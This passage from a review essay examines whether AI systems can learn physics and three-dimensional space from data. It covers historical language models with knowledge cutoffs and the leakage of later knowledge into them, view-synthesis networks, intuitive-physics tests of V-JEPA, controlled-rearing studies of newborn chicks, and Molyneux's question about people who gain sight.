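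The experiment also never tested the models' priors. A force that pauses for ten seconds after any push is nothing like the laws in textbooks, so a model trained on them would reasonably assign it a low probability. That could be why a model doesn't investigate when a ball restarts. One could test this by comparing how models respond to altered laws that are equally complicated but resemble textbook physics to different degrees.

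LongChang doesn't tell the models what their task is, but it does give them a basic description of the world. Like AI-Newton, they receive a list of separate objects with three coordinates each, and LongChang also gives the objects names and colours.

### Withholding later knowledge

The models in these altered worlds have still been trained on modern physics, including general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted this. The paper also describes a version in which the model receives the observations of the time and some "consistency constraints". These constraints would need to be chosen carefully, because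 telling a model which principles its theory has to satisfy could give away much of what Einstein had to work out.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains. To exclude that knowledge, a model has to learn from old text alone, and several now do. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 learned from text from before 1900. Talkie, which has 13 billion adjustable weights, learned from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931.

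Knowledge from after a model's cutoff can still leak into it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this in their own model, TypewriterLM, and asked several historical models about events from before and after their cutoffs. The table shows how often each model could add something correct to the question's description of an event.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff (%) | Events after the cutoff (%) |
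|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

The low figures in the last column don't rule out leakage, because these models also recall little of what they were supposed to learn. GPT-1900 recalled only about one in seven of the earlier events, so its failure to recall a later one is weak evidence that the event was absent from its training data. If the models recalled leaked events as readily as permitted ones, dividing the last column by the one before it would suggest that between 1.5% and 3% of later events had leaked. For an Einstein test, one leaked lecture on curved space could matter more than dozens of leaked accounts of battles, and questions about historical events would probably not detect it.

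Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue. The catalogue dated some journals by the year of their first issue, so later volumes got past the filter. Leaks can also come from the training that teaches a model to answer questions. GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern language model wrote freely. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the historical passage each answer was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the".

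Another check is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. These models do assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, but that doesn't prove the cutoffs held. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applied a similar test to Chinese models and found that models of older text showed a drop whether or not their training text stopped at the cutoff.

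For now, we would learn very little from a failed Einstein test, because the historical models are so weak. On the harder part of a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing among four answers would give about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, GPT-1900 23.9% and Talkie 35.6%. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to find general relativity, whatever texts it was trained on.

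### What a library from 1911 contains

A success would be extremely impressive, but the model would start with a great deal of relevant knowledge. By 1911, physicists had published special relativity and Minkowski's account of space and time as a four-dimensional spacetime. Mathematicians had Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and the calculus for working in them. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. Einstein had published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity would bend light. Some of this work was in German, so a model trained only on English text would get less of it.

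Some writers doubt that a language model could succeed even with this start. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises Tom Zahavy's argument that Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so Einstein's theory could not have come from compressing data. Zahavy argues that it came from imagining how it would feel to fall in a lift, which a system without a body cannot do. His point about data resembles titotal's about the apple. His point about bodies is weaker in this test, because Einstein had written down his conclusion about the falling observer before 1911. A model could read that conclusion without having the experience, but would still have to do the long mathematical work that followed.

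An earlier cutoff would remove more physics and mathematics: special relativity with a cutoff in 1900, Riemann's geometry with one in 1850, and Newton's laws with one in 1680. It would also leave much less text to train on, and most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century. But no cutoff would remove space, objects, weight or falling, because people have always written about them. A model trained on any human library gets these concepts from the text, whereas the machine with the webcam would have to find them in the pixels.

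## Whether vision needs built-in three-dimensional space

Human writing is full of references to space, but a photograph is only a grid of numbers, so researchers can train vision networks with more or less built-in geometry and measure how much it helps. Newborn animals allow a similar comparison because experimenters can control everything the animals see, though not what they are born with.

### Drawing a scene from a new viewpoint

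In novel view synthesis, a program receives a few photographs of a scene and must draw what a camera would see from another position. Most successful programs have had a 3D model of the scene built in. Some fill the space with small coloured blobs and use a fixed formula to project them onto the new picture. Such a program resembles a reasoner whose language includes the SCENE instruction.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *LVSM*, removed both the model and the formula. Their transformer learns from examples how to convert patches of the given photographs into patches of the new one. On RealEstate10K, a collection of videos of homes, it achieved a PSNR of 29.67, against 28.10 for the best rival with 3D built in. PSNR, a measure of accuracy, rises by 10 when the squared error falls to a tenth, so this difference means about 30% less squared error. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling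 View Synthesis Transformers*, beat the previous best results with another network of this kind, using much less training computation.

Jin and colleagues describe their approach, LVSM, as having "minimal 3D inductive bias". That is a fair description of the network, but its input contains a good deal of geometry. For every photograph, the program receives the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and uses them to describe each pixel's line of sight with six numbers. In a four-dimensional world, the same kind of description would take ten. LVSM therefore starts with some prior knowledge of our space, because its designers chose a description that suits three dimensions.

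*The Less You Depend, The More You Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how the value of built-in geometry changes with the amount of data. The table gives accuracy scores after training on different numbers of RealEstate10K scenes.

| Network | 3D scene model built in | Camera positions supplied | 1,202 scenes | 4,121 | 16,449 | 66,033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSplat | yes | all | 25.24 | 26.06 | 26.38 | 26.45 |
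| LVSM | no | all | 25.67 | 26.52 | 27.11 | 27.60 |
| NoPoSplat | yes | new view only | 25.09 | 25.33 | 25.43 | 25.46 |
| PT-LVSM | no | new view only | 20.80 | 22.92 | 24.54 | 26.00 |
| UP-LVSM | no | none | 21.03 | 23.97 | 26.90 | 28.82 |

The clearest comparison is between NoPoSplat, which has a built-in 3D model, and PT-LVSM, which doesn't. When trained on about 1,200 scenes, PT-LVSM had 2.7 times the squared error of NoPoSplat, but with 66,000 scenes it did better than NoPoSplat. The comparison between LVSM and MVSplat fits this pattern less well. Even with the smallest training set, LVSM scored slightly higher than MVSplat on one measure of picture quality, though two other measures favoured MVSplat.

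The webcam argument concerns a learner with far less data than any column of this table. On two other collections of scenes, all three networks without a 3D model failed to train when they had only about 200 scenes. The results support the view that a network can learn what it needs about space from a great many pictures, but they also suggest that built-in knowledge helps most when there are few.

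UP-LVSM has the best score even though it receives no camera positions. It determines which view to draw by reducing the target picture to seven numbers, which are too few to carry much of the picture itself. Access to the target picture accounts for little of the network's success. After Wang and colleagues trained it further on 1,202 scenes with known camera positions, they could specify the view by camera position instead, and the score fell only to 28.41.

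The network still relies on geometry supplied by humans. Three of its seven numbers stand for a position and four for a rotation in three-dimensional space, and a fixed formula expands them into the same six-number lines of sight that LVSM uses. It also starts with DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained. Wang and colleagues changed the phrase "without any 3D knowledge" in their paper's title to "with minimal 3D knowledge", which is more accurate.

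Surprisingly, the network did better with less information. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the camera positions, which software has to estimate from the footage. They tested this explanation on computer-generated objects, whose camera positions are exact. After training on 128,000 objects, LVSM scored 30.22 and UP-LVSM only 26.12. The problem on real footage therefore seems to have been inaccurate geometry rather than geometry in general.

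### Whether the networks learn viewpoints

A network can produce good new views without representing viewpoints. If it has photographs from either side of the target view, it can blend them, and the numbers that supposedly describe the camera may only record how to mix the two. *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable* (Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann, 2025) tests for this by using the camera numbers from one video in a different scene. If the numbers describe viewpoints, the camera should follow the same path in both. Two earlier designs failed this test, including RayZer, which forces the numbers into the form of a position and rotation in three-dimensional space.

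Their own network, XFactor, scored more than five times as high. In the first stage of training, it gets only one photograph besides the target, so it can't blend several. The designers also usually give it one half of both pictures for working out how the camera moved, and the other half for drawing the result. This makes it less likely to copy the target's pixels into the camera code. Building in the form of 3D movement made transfer worse, lowering the score of an otherwise similar network from 39.4 to 26.4 on one collection.

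Of these networks, XFactor is the best evidence that a machine can learn about viewpoints without having three-dimensional space built in. Much the same training could have been used in a four-dimensional world, after adapting the network to that world's images. The training did rely on the knowledge that masking or recolouring a picture leaves the camera's path unchanged, and on four large collections of footage in which the camera moves and the scene stays still.

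*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports networks that match people's accuracy at judging the 3D shapes of arbitrary objects and make similar errors. The networks had no built-in assumptions about objects, but they learned by predicting camera location and depth, so they didn't have to discover that a scene has depth.

### Learning physics from video

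Drawing a still scene requires no expectation that objects will fall, or that they continue to exist when out of sight. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such expectations in V-JEPA, a Meta network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Its encoder converts video into lists of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers for whatever is hidden. Because the encoder learns too, it can leave out details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

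The test comes from research on infants. Researchers give the network two nearly identical videos, one of which shows a physically impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They measure how far each video departs from the network's predictions, and count the result as correct if the impossible video departs further.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real video. Untrained copies of the network scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A network that predicts pixels did only slightly better, as did two language models that accept video.

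In a detailed comparison on these tests, V-JEPA did well on whether objects persist and move continuously, but was not significantly better than untrained networks on colour changes, solidity or collisions. For each property, the researchers generally chose the length of earlier video that gave the best score, so the figures show roughly the best V-JEPA can do.

A version trained repeatedly on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on each property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without having it built in. That conclusion depends on whether the scores measure understanding, and later work gives several reasons for doubt.

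*IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a harder test with realistic lighting and moving cameras. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on the new test. V-JEPA 2, trained on about 1.7 million hours, scored 52%, and people scored 96%. Su and colleagues suggest that children may also need to connect what they see with their own movements, which the videos don't record.

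Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a region where a moving ball has just gone out of sight. They compared the prediction with the network's encodings of two videos, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. At first, one version's predictions were closer to the encoding with the ball in 92% of scenes, but about a quarter of a second later this was true in none. A faint trace of the ball remained, and the same version tracked the ball for about a second when the researchers hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its training.

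Brief extra training on balls in boxes taught the network to expect the ball when a box opened and raised its IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without boxes also raised the score, so a higher score doesn't show that a network has learned that hidden objects persist.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a problem with the measure of surprise itself. They showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling.

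| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Gap | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the network understands support. In other tests, repeating a single frame raised the error, and changing the colour of a whole clip lowered it. These experiments used later versions of the network than the one that scored 98%, so they don't directly refute that result. However, the original test also relied on prediction error.

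A different way of training gives better results with children's video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to predict the second of two video frames from the whole first frame and a tenth of the patches in the second. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the patches from the second mainly add information about how things have moved. When the researchers nudge one patch of an object, the network predicts which other patches will move with it, which reveals the object's outline.

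The network learned from 868 hours of video from 34 children, and did nearly as well on most tasks when trained on 132 hours from one child. It judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and it was nearly always right about simple interactions such as a hand pushing an object. V-JEPA 2 did worse on the physics test when trained on the same children's videos, so the choice of learning method matters. The physics test did not include hidden objects, though.

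The depth result also depended partly on the designers. They gave the network pictures from two side-by-side viewpoints and measured how far each point shifted between them, since nearer points shift more. The network had learned to match the points, but the designers supplied the rule for converting shifts into depth. Even one child's 132 hours, sampled at one frame a second, would come to 475,200 frames.

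### What people still supply

None of these systems learned from arbitrary images, and most of them received some geometry from their designers.

| Work | Geometry that people supplied | Other human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | camera positions, lens settings and lines of sight | footage of scenes that stay still |
| Wang and colleagues (UP-LVSM) | the form of the camera code; lens settings; lines of sight | a previously trained image encoder |
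| Mitchel and colleagues | none specific to three dimensions | masks and colour changes that preserve the camera's path |
| Garrido and colleagues | a grid with height, width and time | which videos to train on |
| Aw and colleagues | the rule for calculating depth | which parts of each frame to hide |

All five systems also receive pixels in their correct places. This is probably a minor advantage for a network with plenty of data, because Le Roux and colleagues' program could recover the layout from images whose pixels had been shuffled.

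The choice of footage may matter more. People usually keep the camera upright, point it at something interesting and hold it there long enough for a viewer to follow. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA learned the most about physics from tutorial videos and performed almost at chance when trained on short clips of people handling objects. Video from a child's head camera avoids professional framing, but the child still chooses where to look and often causes the events in view.

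### Core knowledge and newborn chicks

The core-knowledge view, closely associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, holds that people have a few innate or early-developing systems for thinking about objects, space, number and other basic features of the world. These systems evolved long ago, and other animals share some of them. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-old infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a box hidden behind it. This suggests that they expected the box to still be there even though they could no longer see it.

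By five months, however, an infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 1,200 hours of visual experience, more than the 868 hours of children's video that Aw and colleagues used. To find out what an animal can do with less visual experience, researchers use controlled rearing, in which a newborn sees only what the experimenter allows.

Chicks are well suited to this because they can walk on their first day and need no parent. Justin Wood's research group raises them in chambers where the only objects they see are virtual ones on screens. A chick becomes attached to the first object it sees, so the experimenter can later show that object from a new angle on one screen and a different object on another, and measure which screen the chick prefers. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* adds that birds and mammals process sensory input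 with similar brain circuits, so the results may be relevant to people.

*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) reports that chicks could recognise an object from new viewpoints after seeing three images of it, each turned 15 degrees from the next. Simple models of the retina and the first stage of visual processing could not explain this. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities, including object permanence, in chicks raised with a single object, and calls this "one-shot" learning.

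A chick has much longer to study its three images than the agent in the webcam argument has to study its three frames. If the chick took in ten views a second for twelve hours, it would receive 432,000 in a day. It can also walk about, though this mostly gives it different views of a flat screen. Recognising an object from a new angle is also much easier than working out that space has three dimensions. A learner might recognise the object by noticing which features change little between one view and the next.

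The chicks' abilities also depend on what they see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised virtual objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks may hatch without a general understanding of solid shape, or they may have one but be unable to apply it to drawings.

For *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), Lee, Gujarathi and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and trained convolutional networks on the views a chick would get there. The networks solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. Convolutional networks do have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) extends the comparison to transformers, which have less of this structure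 built in.

Lee and colleagues showed that a learner can pass these tests without built-in knowledge of three-dimensional space, but chicks may still have such knowledge, since a chick and a network could reach the same answer in different ways. A chick that learns quickly might inherit knowledge of solid objects, or only a general bias, such as a tendency to treat successive views as views of the same thing.

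Part of its learning may have happened before it hatched. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina of a developing embryo, and neighbouring cells tend to fire together. A brain could use this pattern to work out which cells are next to each other, much as Le Roux and colleagues' program put shuffled pixels in order. So even if an animal has an ability when it first sees, evolution may not have specified that ability in detail.

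The chambers could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could raise some chicks with ordinary rotating objects and others with projections of objects that rotate in four dimensions, with both sets matched for how much the picture changes from moment to moment. If both groups learned equally well, that would favour a general bias. If only the first group learned, inherited knowledge of three-dimensional space would be more likely.

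### People who gain sight

In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone on gaining vision. Richard Held and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five young people who had been blind or nearly blind from birth until surgery. The patients could distinguish objects by sight but could not match them to objects they knew by touch, though they learned to do so soon afterwards. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes the same initial result in a study of five patients aged 8 to 17.

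These patients had years of experience with solid objects and moving through space. Their initial failure suggests that having a concept of a three-dimensional shape is not enough to recognise that shape in an image. A machine that had invented three-dimensional geometry for mathematical reasons, as Yudkowsky imagines, would still have to learn how its geometry relates to pixels. The patients' quick progress is more encouraging for Yudkowsky's argument, but they could handle objects while looking at them, which the machine with the webcam cannot do.

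The result doesn't settle whether knowledge of space is innate, because someone could be born with a concept of a cube and still have to learn what a cube looks like. Schwenkler (2015), in *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, endorses an argument that innate concepts give reason to expect success only if sight and touch also share a common code, or the brain translates between them automatically.

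Schwenkler also doubts that Held's patients could see the shapes properly. They did well at matching one seen object to another, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that they might have done this by comparing simple features, such as the number of lines. If so, they failed to match sight with touch because they had not yet formed a visual impression of the whole shape.

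Easier shapes might not solve the problem. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* points out that simpler visual tasks make it easier for patients to reason out the answer. A patient who sees corners on one object and none on the other could work out which is the cube without recognising it. The paper suggests looking at how patients reach their answers, since recognition is usually much faster than deliberate reasoning.
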